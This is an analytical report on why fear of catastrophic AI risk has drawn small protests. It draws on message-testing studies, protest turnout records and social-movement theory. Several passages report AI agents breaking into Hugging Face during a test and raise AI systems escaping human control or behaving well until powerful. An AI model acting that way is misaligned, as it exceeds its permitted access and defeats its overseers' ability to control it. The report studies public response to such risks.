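More than one in four participants also signed a genuine petition during the study, calling for AI to be regulated. Signing takes a few seconds, but it is better evidence than a promise to act later.

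The lab's findings help explain why extinction did so badly. People were more willing to act on harms that are happening now, and on harms to others, especially people they feel responsible for. The lab's Truthout article, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, reports that anger, not fear or anxiety, was the emotion most strongly associated with action. A machine that might kill everyone in several years is frightening, but people find it hard to be angry with it because it doesn't exist yet.

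This explanation is plausible, but the trial supports it less firmly than it supports the ranking. The lab could randomise what people read, but not how they felt about it. People already inclined to protest may also get angry more easily, so anger and action would go together even if anger had no effect. The environmental argument may also have succeeded because readers could imagine winning. As the lab points out in the same article, a data centre needs a planning application and a water permit, and elected officials can refuse them.

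The trial also shows that concern predicts action poorly. Job loss is the problem people mention most often without prompting, yet it scored far below environmental harm. In a 2025 survey of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%). In the British trial, relationships scored much lower than jobs.

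### Jobs and children in an American test

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages about extinction did worst, but in this study those about jobs and children did best. The paper is a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

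The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Making people choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where many people give everything a high mark. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

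Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second, while those about weapons of mass destruction had what Trippenbach and colleagues call "modest engagement". People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive.

But the method can only rank the 18 messages against each other. Respondents had to pick a worst message from every set of four, however persuasive all four were, and one message would have come first even if none of them worked. The test had no control group that saw no messages, so it doesn't show that talking about jobs makes anyone more likely to act. Trippenbach and colleagues say they wanted to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. But they report asking respondents to choose the most "compelling" message, and people can find a message compelling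 without acting on it.

Their own focus groups give reason to doubt that the threat to jobs would mobilise many people. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This may be why job losses did only moderately well in the British trial, though that trial also included the environment as an alternative, which the American test did not.

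Each theme was represented by only three messages, so a single message could change a theme's average considerably. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. Better messages about extinction might also have raised that theme's score, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than a message's style.

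The paper also overstates how consistent the result was. Its abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results section the theme ranked last or second-to-last for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The third-placed theme, weapons of mass destruction, is also a catastrophic risk, and laboratories and governments take it seriously. It appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So Americans don't seem to dismiss a danger just because it could kill huge numbers of people. They may find an enemy with such a weapon more believable than a machine that escapes human control.

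### Three proposed psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons, all from earlier psychological research, why people don't respond to warnings of extinction. The message test shows that the extinction messages were unpopular but doesn't test why.

**Mortality avoidance.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause deep anxiety, and people protect themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and pushing the reminder away. If so, a slogan about everyone dying would get attention but make people defensive.

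The test results don't fit well with this as a complete explanation. In the focus groups on children, participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Their stories are also reminders of death, yet messages about children did very well. Trippenbach and colleagues also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in changing public opinion. They argue that nuclear war was less abstract, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That is a good answer to the objection that extinction is too abstract to move people, but it doesn't support the theory about death, since the pictures of Hiroshima would have made viewers think about dying even more.

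**Exponential growth bias.** People tend to underestimate quantities that keep doubling. If AI systems begin to improve AI systems, progress could speed up in this way, and an accurate forecast would sound absurd to most people. This bias might explain why some YouGov respondents expected AI in 2036 to be much like AI today. It would be a kind of knowledge deficit, since someone who misjudges how fast AI is improving lacks important knowledge, but one that is hard to correct by teaching. Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that even highly educated people who know about the bias have it, so it may affect AI researchers too.

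The self-reference effect means that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The effect concerns memory, so it doesn't show that people won't act on what they can't relate to their own lives. That inference seems reasonable, and it agrees with the British finding that people respond to harms that are close in time. But the ranking could have other explanations. Respondents might think that extinction is unlikely, or that signing a petition wouldn't prevent it.

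Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 extinction statement, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until stories about AI and suicide appeared in late August 2025. This evidence comes from real behaviour, but not from a randomised experiment. The suicide stories differed from the statement in many ways, including that they involved a victim, a grieving family and a company to sue.

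Separating the barriers would take a different experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to read one of several versions of the same warning. One version could dwell on death, another could explain how doubling works, and a third could follow a single family. If the version about the family did the most to move people to act, even though the family dies in it, for example, fear of death would seem a much less important barrier.

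### Whether learning about the danger increases worry

Reading about catastrophic risk seems to make the public more worried about it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They mainly wanted to know whether such warnings distract people from problems AI is already causing, as critics claim.

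They found no sign of this. People who encountered warnings of extinction became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and they still gave the present harms priority. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called the extinction story "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. Any bias she had probably didn't favour the people who tell that story, which makes the finding more believable.

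The result partly supports the knowledge-deficit explanation, since people worried more after hearing the warning. But they still cared more about other problems, and the experiments measured concern rather than protest. For the explanation to hold, worry must also lead to action, and extinction scored 14 out of 100 on moving people to act.

A much smaller pilot study, which Wilson describes on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a large effect on worry. People spent three minutes reading an article on superintelligence that used an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to choose an adult to run it, but can't tell honest candidates from ones who only pretend to be honest. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

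People who have just read an alarming article can guess what answer the researcher wants, so the true effect may be smaller. The result is still very different from Field's, in which AI experts barely changed their views after a short reading. Members of the public have usually thought less about the subject and have fewer objections ready.

The public can also learn that experts are worried, which takes less time than learning why. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes an earlier round of research in the United States that tried this. The firm told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups received the same information, so ignorance of the warnings can't explain the difference, but conservatives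 may have trusted the messengers less.

In Brodeur's online experiment, negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation by about the same amount whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. The messenger may matter more when it is someone many people already have an opinion of, such as Elon Musk, than when it is an unnamed scientist.

In its earlier round, Engagious also found that people supported six AI policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for such policies could therefore win public approval without persuading anyone that AI might end the world. But the finding doesn't show who would campaign for them.

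### How far the results apply outside a survey

Some of the organisations that ran these tests have a stake in the results. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for mobilising the public through everyday concerns, and they present much of their case, based partly on search trends and the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, before they report the message test. But they also take extinction risk seriously and say that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail.

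Social Change Lab has links to the climate movement. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent supporters. The lab found that environmental harms mobilise people best, and it then recommended that climate organisers campaign on data centres. Pre-registration stopped it from changing the analysis to suit that conclusion, but the way the 11 arguments were written could still have affected the results, since a vivid text about water shortages will mobilise people more than a dull one about superintelligence.

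The proposal warned that messages which work in a controlled setting might fail to mobilise people in practice. A campaign can test this more directly. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion on a trial that covered over 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities and measured what they clicked on. These users weren't paid survey participants and could scroll past the advertisements. However, clicking on an advertisement is much easier than spending a day at a protest.

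A few minutes of reading is also very different from months of news. Social Change Lab saw that the news can change people's answers quickly. Participants wrote much more about their anger over children's safety during the week when the scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok peaked. The American test and the British trial both came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before Jacob Coxon's warning that September. Extinction might score higher now, because Coxon named the companies he blamed and the break-in had already happened, which gave readers someone to be angry with and a present danger.

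Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The article also describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before. After a summer of growing alarm about catastrophic risk, she joined the protest group Pull the Plug and helped disrupt a technology industry dinner in London.

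Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, so 681 volunteers is about seven per million. That fits the finding that a warning of extinction doesn't move most people to act. At that rate, though, we would expect only 0.002 volunteers in a group of 315 people. Because the trials measured the average response, an argument could fail to move nearly everyone and still recruit more committed activists than any other, without this showing up in the British index or the American ranking.

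Campaign groups could find out which AI risks move people to act by advertising the same meeting with different arguments in randomly chosen towns, then counting how many people come and how many are still involved six months later.

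## How many people have protested, and about what

By most counts, no protest about the dangers of advanced AI had drawn more than about 1,000 people by late November 2026, and the largest in the United States drew about 400. Far more people have taken action over AI's effects on jobs, creative work and local communities.

### Protests about advanced AI

The table lists the main protests since 2023 in which the future dangers of advanced AI were at least one of the themes.

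| Date | Place | Organiser | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2025 | London | PauseAI UK | A pause in developing the most advanced AI | 2 at the first protest, under 50 at the largest |
| 2024–2025 | San Francisco, at OpenAI | Stop AI | A permanent ban on AGI | Small groups, with arrests |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A pause | A few dozen |
| September 2025 | London and San Francisco | Individual activists | An end to the race to build advanced AI | 3 hunger strikers |
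| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Public support for a pause from company heads | About 300 at the peak |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | A promise from each company to pause if the others do | Up to 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and others | The same promise | 350–400 |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, at a technology conference | Stop the AI Race | An end to the race | About two dozen |
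| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development and new laws | About two dozen at OpenAI |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco, Paris and other cities | Stop the AI Race | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence | About 150 in San Francisco, 100 in Paris |
| 19 November 2026 | New York and San Francisco | Several groups | Various, including a ban on AI that improves itself | About 30 in New York, 90 in San Francisco |
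| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | A pause and stricter regulation | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |

PauseAI's British branch started with a two-person protest outside Google DeepMind's London office. Alistair Stewart organised it, and the other protester was Joseph Miller, who now runs the branch and told the story to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) describes PauseAI protests in several countries on 21 October that year and advertises another at Bletchley Park, where governments were about to hold the first AI Safety Summit. The British branch grew slowly, though. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) recalls that its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people when he began working on the branch nearly full-time, about a year earlier.

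Members of Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Guido Reichstadter did the same outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Trazzi then founded Stop the AI Race, which organised most of the San Francisco protests in the table.

His group's central demand is that the head of every major laboratory promise to stop developing frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. A company could make this promise without slowing down until its competitors agreed, so the demand is much weaker than the ban Stop AI wants. By November the group was asking governments instead, and wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty at their forthcoming summit.

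### Conflicting counts

Estimates of turnout at the London march of February 2026 vary widely. In a press release, PauseAI (2026) reported a turnout of more than 300. Pull the Plug, a newer group that campaigns mainly about AI's present harms, told Transformer that 500 people had come over the whole day, including a discussion after the march. A volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) that she had marched with "thousands" of people.

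The first two figures could both be right. Miller explains that PauseAI UK tries to estimate peak attendance, while people come and go during the day. He calls the 300 "highly uncertain" because the crowd was too big for anyone to see all of it at once. The volunteer's figure is much harder to believe, since both organisers had good reason to report thousands if thousands had come.

Milad Haghani, an expert on crowds, told the fact-checking organisation Full Fact that both sides in politics tend to exaggerate the size of their rallies and that some people have no idea what a million people look like. He compared a crowd of a million to 40 tightly packed Westminster Bridges placed end to end. At that density, one bridge would hold 25,000 people, and the February marchers would have filled about 1% of it.

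The counts for the London march in November also differ. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported that hundreds of people walked from near the BBC to Downing Street, while a correspondent for the Russian news agency TASS estimated about 1,000 at what was apparently the same event. "Hundreds" could mean 300 or 900, so the size of the difference is unclear.

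Crowd estimates for the San Francisco protests differ less. Financial Express (2026) gave about 400 for the July march, and the German site RF-News' *San Francisco* gave about 350. Trazzi claimed nearly 200 for the March protest, while a reporter in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated "between a few dozen and a couple hundred".

### Whether the protests are growing

PauseAI UK has published a chart in which its protests double in size every seven months. When a commenter questioned the figure, Miller replied that nobody should take it seriously as a specific number and that his main point was that growth was accelerating. At that rate, protests would grow from 300 people in February to about 700 by the November march, which is consistent with either reported count.

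The February figure may also understate the growth, because about half the marchers came with Pull the Plug. Some came for both groups, so Miller thinks PauseAI's share was a little over 150. PauseAI UK organised the November march, where protesters carried placards such as "AI is an extinction threat". If nearly all the November marchers shared that concern, the number of people marching in London about catastrophic risk at least doubled in nine months and may have risen sixfold.

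Even so, if protests start at 300 people and double in size every seven months, they will take almost seven years to reach a million. Miller hopes to organise a march of that size in Westminster, but he doesn't expect steady growth alone to produce it. In his scenario, the march follows an AI disaster that makes millions of people feel personally threatened.

San Francisco is an exception to the pattern. Turnout there rose from at most 200 in March to around 400 in July, then fell to about 150 in November. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's warning had spread around the world. Only about two dozen people came to a weekday morning rally nine days after that warning (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

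The fall in November may be misleading, because Stop the AI Race was organising in many places at once. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports rallies in about 20 cities, including Montreal and Berlin, and gives an organiser's count of about 100 people for Paris. If the rallies averaged 100 people, about 2,000 took part, five times as many as in July. But large cities with established groups probably drew more than the others, so the total could easily have been under 1,000.

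### One marcher for every 350,000 believers

In an October 2025 YouGov poll, 53% of American adults said AI was likely to destroy humanity. The United States has about 267 million adults, so that share would be roughly 142 million people. The largest American march drew about 400 people, or about one for every 350,000 who held that belief.

This ratio somewhat exaggerates the gap, because few people from elsewhere in the country would travel to San Francisco for an afternoon march. About six million adults live in the Bay Area, and if they share the national view, the ratio there is about 8,000 to one. Using The Argument's poll figure of 27% instead of 53% would cut the national ratio by about half, but either correction still leaves a very large gap.

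A general reluctance to protest can't explain why so few people protest about AI either. *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (San Francisco Bay Times, 2026) reports that an estimated 9 million Americans joined around 3,000 demonstrations on 17 October 2026. By that estimate, the average event drew about 3,000 people, more than seven times the turnout of the largest American march about AI. Even if the true total was half that estimate, millions of Americans gave up part of a Saturday for a political cause.

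Three days later Irreplaceable, a new organisation founded by climate activists and by leaders of civil rights groups and trade unions, held its national walkout over AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United among the partners. Yet KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) counted only about two dozen people outside OpenAI. The walkout was on a Tuesday, when many people had to work, and turnout may have been higher in other cities.

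### What the marchers were protesting about

Many people in these small crowds came for reasons other than extinction. At the February march in London, Transformer's reporter often heard about data centres and their use of water, and met three picture-book authors and illustrators who feared that AI would replace them. One had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". In July, the San Francisco marchers complained about rents, job cuts and environmental damage as well as existential risk. At the October walkout, one sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

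The protests on the day Anthropic's shares began trading had even more mixed aims. According to the Arabic-language news site Elbadil, protesters in New York also wanted an end to wars and to the immigration enforcement agency ICE, while a group in San Francisco called for a worldwide ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Counting everyone at such events as a protester against catastrophic risk would overstate how many people protest about it.

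The marchers also varied in how much they knew about AI. The San Francisco crowd in July included people who worked in the industry, and one man in London had a master's degree in computational intelligence. He doubted that existing models could cause a catastrophe but was alarmed by how quickly they were improving. But the London marchers whom the reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the biggest AI story of that week, hadn't been following it.

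In November a 33-year-old London marcher called Chris told Anadolu, in an interview published by Yeni Şafak, that his fears sounded "very science fiction". He then pointed to the many experts warning that superintelligence might be only a year or two away. Evidently people can march about extinction because they trust worried experts, without mastering the technical arguments. A handful of interviews is too few to tell how common this is.

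### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence", and others in AI safety quickly condemned it too.

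Many commenters on Reddit and Instagram were delighted by the violence, and some asked where they could contribute to bail. Transformer argues that this kind of anger needs a political outlet, which a broad movement could provide. The comments show that hostility towards AI executives extends well beyond people who worry about extinction, but they don't show how common approval of the violence was.

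### Strikes, boycotts and data centres

The 2023 Hollywood strikes were far larger than any march about superintelligence. About 11,500 screenwriters went on strike in May for almost five months. The actors' union, which has around 160,000 members, joined them in July for nearly four months. AI was only one of the issues, alongside pay and fees for repeat showings of their work, so the strikers shouldn't all be counted as protesters against AI. But both unions won limits on its use. For example, studios can't make writers use AI, and they need an actor's consent to create a digital replica of them.

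Artists have kept organising since then. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes campaigns over copyright, jobs and creative control that began on social media and moved beyond it. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes groups now challenging technology companies, including housing campaigners and schoolchildren.

Opponents of data centres have had the most tangible success. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, found that 20 American projects worth $98 billion were delayed or refused between April and June 2025 amid local and state opposition. These were two-thirds of the projects it was following. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as the year before.

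These figures probably overstate the protesters' power a little, because a delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer who blames the neighbours may also have run short of money or electricity. But a few dozen residents at a planning meeting can sometimes stop a billion-dollar building, while 400 people protesting outside OpenAI have not stopped any model. In Britain, the environmental group Global Action Plan coordinated several demonstrations against data centres on the same weekend as the February march.

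Boycotts are harder to measure. The QuitGPT campaign, one of the groups behind the July march, asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its early complaints were about political donations by OpenAI's president and the use of OpenAI's technology in immigration enforcement. It gained support in early 2026 when OpenAI agreed to supply the US military. The campaign claimed in March that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but this included people who had only shared a post or signed up on its website, so the number who stopped paying could be much smaller.

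The closest thing to mass action on catastrophic risk is a petition that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Anyone could sign it, unlike the laboratory employees' letter of July 2026, and well over 100,000 people did. Its preamble also mentioned job losses and threats to civil liberties, so some signatories may have cared more about those than about extinction.

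Whether the public has mobilised over AI therefore depends on what counts as mobilising. Workers have gone on strike partly because of AI, residents have stopped data centres, and more than 100,000 people have signed a petition against superintelligence. But fear of a catastrophe has led few people to do anything more demanding than sign a petition.

### What turnout measures

Turnout depends on whether people are able to attend a protest as well as on how worried they are. When a commenter pointed out that PauseAI UK's protest in February 2025 was unusually small, Miller said that he had been busy and had put far less work into it, and that attendance always rises with the effort put into organising. A crowd of 50 may therefore mean that few people care, or that the organiser had little time to prepare.

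It also leaves out people who take easier steps than protesting. Foot reported that tens of thousands had signed up to Pause AI's campaign within days of the September warnings. That is some evidence for the knowledge-deficit explanation, since many of them acted as soon as they heard that researchers were frightened. But even if the TASS count is right and every November marcher in London was a new supporter, at most about one in twenty new supporters marched.

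Head counts don't measure how much time each protester gives. In early 2026 PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. With this small base it had persuaded more than 60 British politicians to sign a letter criticising Google DeepMind over its safety commitments, and had helped to arrange a parliamentary debate. It had also written an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which the MP Iqbal Mohamed proposed. Its film screening in Parliament was less successful, with two MPs and one member of the House of Lords in the audience.

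Pull the Plug has called another march in London for 5 December 2026. The invitation, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covers surveillance, misinformation, copyright and data centres, but not extinction. The march starts near the BBC, as the PauseAI march did two weeks earlier, so the two turnouts will allow a rough comparison of how many Londoners will march over each set of concerns.

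## Why concern has not become a mass movement

Not knowing how dangerous AI might be seems to explain only part of why few people protest. After Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, many people signed up to Pause AI's campaign, as we would expect if they had lacked knowledge, but very few of them marched. Perhaps most people saw only a headline and never learned the arguments. In that case the people who know the arguments best should protest the most, yet Holly Elmore's impression is that they tend to dislike protesting.

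Rival explanations focus on what worried people would gain by marching, who would organise them, whom they would blame and whether they think protest would work. These explanations also imply which AI issues should draw crowds, so we can test them on strikes and data centre disputes as well as marches about extinction.

### What one marcher can expect to gain

In a 1965 theory, which he summarises in *collective action* (2008), Olson challenged economists' assumption that people with a common interest would act together to pursue it. If a protest makes AI safer, everyone benefits, including the people who stayed at home. A self-interested person therefore does best if others march and she doesn't. This is a free rider problem, which can prevent a group from producing something that every member wants (*The Free Rider Problem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

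Someone who learns that AI is very dangerous may still have almost no selfish reason to protest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and each extra marcher removes one ten-millionth of that risk. One marcher then lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. If she values her life at $10 million, close to the figures American government agencies use, the march is worth about ten cents to her. If she then learns that the risk is really 50%, and a marcher still removes one ten-millionth of it, the march is worth fifty cents, which is less than the bus fare.

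Someone who counts all eight billion lives equally gets a different answer. For her, lowering the risk by one in a hundred million saves 80 lives on average, and few other uses of an afternoon would do as much good. Nobody knows how much one marcher changes the risk, and a badly run protest might increase it. But the example shows that whether a worried person marches can depend more on whose lives she takes into account, and on how effective she thinks protest is, than on how much she knows about AI.

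Free riding can't be the whole reason why protests about AI are small. Taken literally, the theory of free riding predicts that almost nobody would join any protest. Yet millions of Americans have joined the No Kings protests, where each person has a negligible effect on the government. People also march out of duty or anger, or because their friends are going.

The theory is better at explaining why some AI issues mobilise people and others don't. Olson writes that groups can overcome the problem if they are small or have selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people can't. A few dozen residents who oppose a data centre are closer to the two neighbours, because each of them can make a visible difference at a planning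 meeting. Hollywood's screenwriters had a selective incentive, because a writer who broke the strike risked her standing in the union. People who fear extinction have neither advantage, since the group that would benefit is all of humanity and nobody can withhold survival from those who didn't march.

Olson's theory also predicts that a few companies with a lot at stake will organise more easily than the public, and they have. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, claims to have raised $140 million. In 2023, the European Commission held 84 senior-level meetings about AI with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to a count cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post by the head of the think tank CeSIA.

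#### An experiment on free riding in Hong Kong

Some people might be willing to march if they knew that others would. If so, they lack information about other people rather than about AI, and a poll showing widespread concern might bring them out. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested a version of this idea on more than 1,200 students in Hong Kong before an annual march for democracy. They asked the students whether they planned to go and how many classmates they expected to go. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen group of the students how many classmates were planning to go.

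Students became less likely to march when they learned that more classmates were going than they had thought, and more likely to when they learned that fewer were. This is what we would expect if people leave protesting to others when they think enough others will do it. Students reported their own attendance, but Cantoni and colleagues point out that students trying to please the researchers would probably have shown the opposite pattern.

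The students may have had other reasons for behaving this way. They thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown, and some may have seen a small march as a better chance to show commitment. Cantoni and colleagues also expect their result to apply mainly to long-running movements under partly democratic governments. A first march against superintelligence in London is quite different, because a tiny crowd there can look pointless or embarrassing. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that people will march once they know most of the public shares their worry.

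### Organisation and money

In the 1970s some sociologists began to argue that discontent is too common to explain why movements arise. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald criticised earlier researchers for assuming that movements grow and shrink with people's grievances. They argued that much depends on whether organisers can find money, staff and members, a view that became known as resource mobilisation theory. Jenkins (1983) reviewed the research in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements* and concluded that how much a population mobilises depends mainly on how well organised it already is.

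People who worry about AI have very little organisation. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that about 500 people in roughly 45 organisations work on AI safety governance worldwide, and that only about a fifth of them do advocacy while the rest do research. The United Nations had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers to its climate talks by 2025. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the climate observers include research institutes and business associations. It is also hard to tell whether weak organisation is a cause or a result of the lack of a mass movement, since donors and volunteers tend to arrive after an issue has become popular.

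AI protests mostly fit the theory. Unions could call many thousands of writers and actors out on strike because they already had members, strike funds and ways to reach everyone. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK also finds that turnout rises with the effort he puts into organising. But the national walkout in October 2026 had established unions and campaign groups as partners and still brought only about two dozen people to OpenAI. Partners can lend their names to an event without asking their members to attend, so turnout may depend more on what organised allies do than on having them.

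### Political allies and openings

Small groups of Americans have protested against nuclear weapons since 1945, but the public has only occasionally joined them in large numbers. *Protest Cycles and Political Process* attributes these waves to changes in the political situation. The danger of nuclear war and the basic facts about it were much the same in quiet years as in years of mass protest. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) reviews a large body of research based on the same idea, that a movement's prospects depend on the politics around it.

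On this view, we would expect more protest about AI when some politicians are sympathetic or a government does something provocative. Both have happened in the United States. According to Transformer, President Biden issued an order on AI safety in 2023 and President Trump rescinded it. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on state AI laws. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control by mid-2026, and that the number was doubling about every five and a half months.

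Protests became larger over the same period but remained small, and the theory can't easily explain why they didn't grow more. Its deeper problem is that almost any result will seem to confirm it if friendly politicians encourage protest and hostile ones provoke it. The theory would be more useful if it predicted which kind of politician leads people to protest.

### Culprits, victims and trigger events

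People are more likely to protest against an injustice than against a harm that might happen. In 2008, Martijn van Zomeren and two colleagues combined the results of more than 180 studies of collective action and found that people were more likely to take part if they felt their group had suffered an injustice, believed the group could succeed and identified strongly with it. These factors depend very little on how much people know about the problem.

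This kind of anger is hard to rouse over extinction from AI, which has no victims yet and no clear culprits. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain AI companies as "good guys", whereas climate campaigners learned long ago not to trust the oil industry. Many safety researchers work for these companies or have friends who do. A movement will struggle to make the public angry with Anthropic if many of its own experts think Anthropic is the best hope of avoiding disaster.

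A dramatic event can supply both victims and culprits. Waging Nonviolence cites the Chernobyl disaster and the murder of George Floyd as examples, but says such events usually strengthen existing movements. If so, an accident would be unlikely to create a movement where none existed.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that an AI accident would have this effect. If a system killed a few people, the companies could blame a technical fault and say they knew how to fix it. An accident too terrible for that excuse might come too late for anyone to regain control. There might also be no warning, if a dangerous system behaved well until it was powerful enough that it no longer had to.

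#### Whether the summer of 2026 was a trigger

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* said that nothing had yet happened that the public could recognise as a sign of catastrophic risk. Shortly afterwards, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which looks like such an event.

The attack seems to have increased membership more than attendance at marches. PauseAI gained volunteers quickly, but fewer people marched in San Francisco in November than in July, before the public knew about the attack. London's march did grow, and rallies spread to more cities. We can't separate the attack's effect from that of Coxon's warning two months later, or from the organisers' extra work in the meantime.

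The response to the attack also largely fit what Sterri and Skjelbred would predict. Yann LeCun blamed the people who had failed to isolate the test, which makes the attack sound like an engineering mistake. The victim was a technology company, and nobody died. An attack that shut down a hospital would probably have had a greater effect, even if it revealed less about what the agents could do.

#### Job losses as a trigger

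Sterri and Skjelbred think that rapid job losses would mobilise far more people than an accident. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical fault than an accident is, and unions could coordinate across borders to demand a ban on advanced AI. But if AI replaces people gradually, many will blame themselves for not retraining, and governments can calm the rest with small concessions.

Sterri and Skjelbred therefore reach the strange conclusion that people who want a ban might temporarily have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects. They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that a plan to hurt workers in order to make them angry would collapse if the workers found out. Their argument about existing unions is more convincing, since the Hollywood strikes won limits on AI in just this way. But the strikes combined a familiar employer, an organised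 workforce, a personal loss and a realistic demand. Disputes over data centres largely combine the same factors, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that some town meetings about them had to move outdoors to fit everyone in. We therefore can't tell from these cases which factor matters most.

### Whether people think they can win

Even people who are frightened and angry about AI may stay at home if they think they can't stop it. If this is right, we would expect people to act where they have some power. Opposition to data centres fits this well, as do the protests by Google staff against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to support drone warfare. Google needed those employees, and it withdrew from the programme. People who protest outside OpenAI have no such leverage, and they may suspect that a Chinese company would carry on even if OpenAI stopped.

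John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad. The truck driver the Associated Press interviewed in October 2026 would be a good test of Sherman's claim, because he already feared AI and felt he had no control over it. But none of the polls and experiments on AI measured whether a sense of futility keeps people from protesting, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

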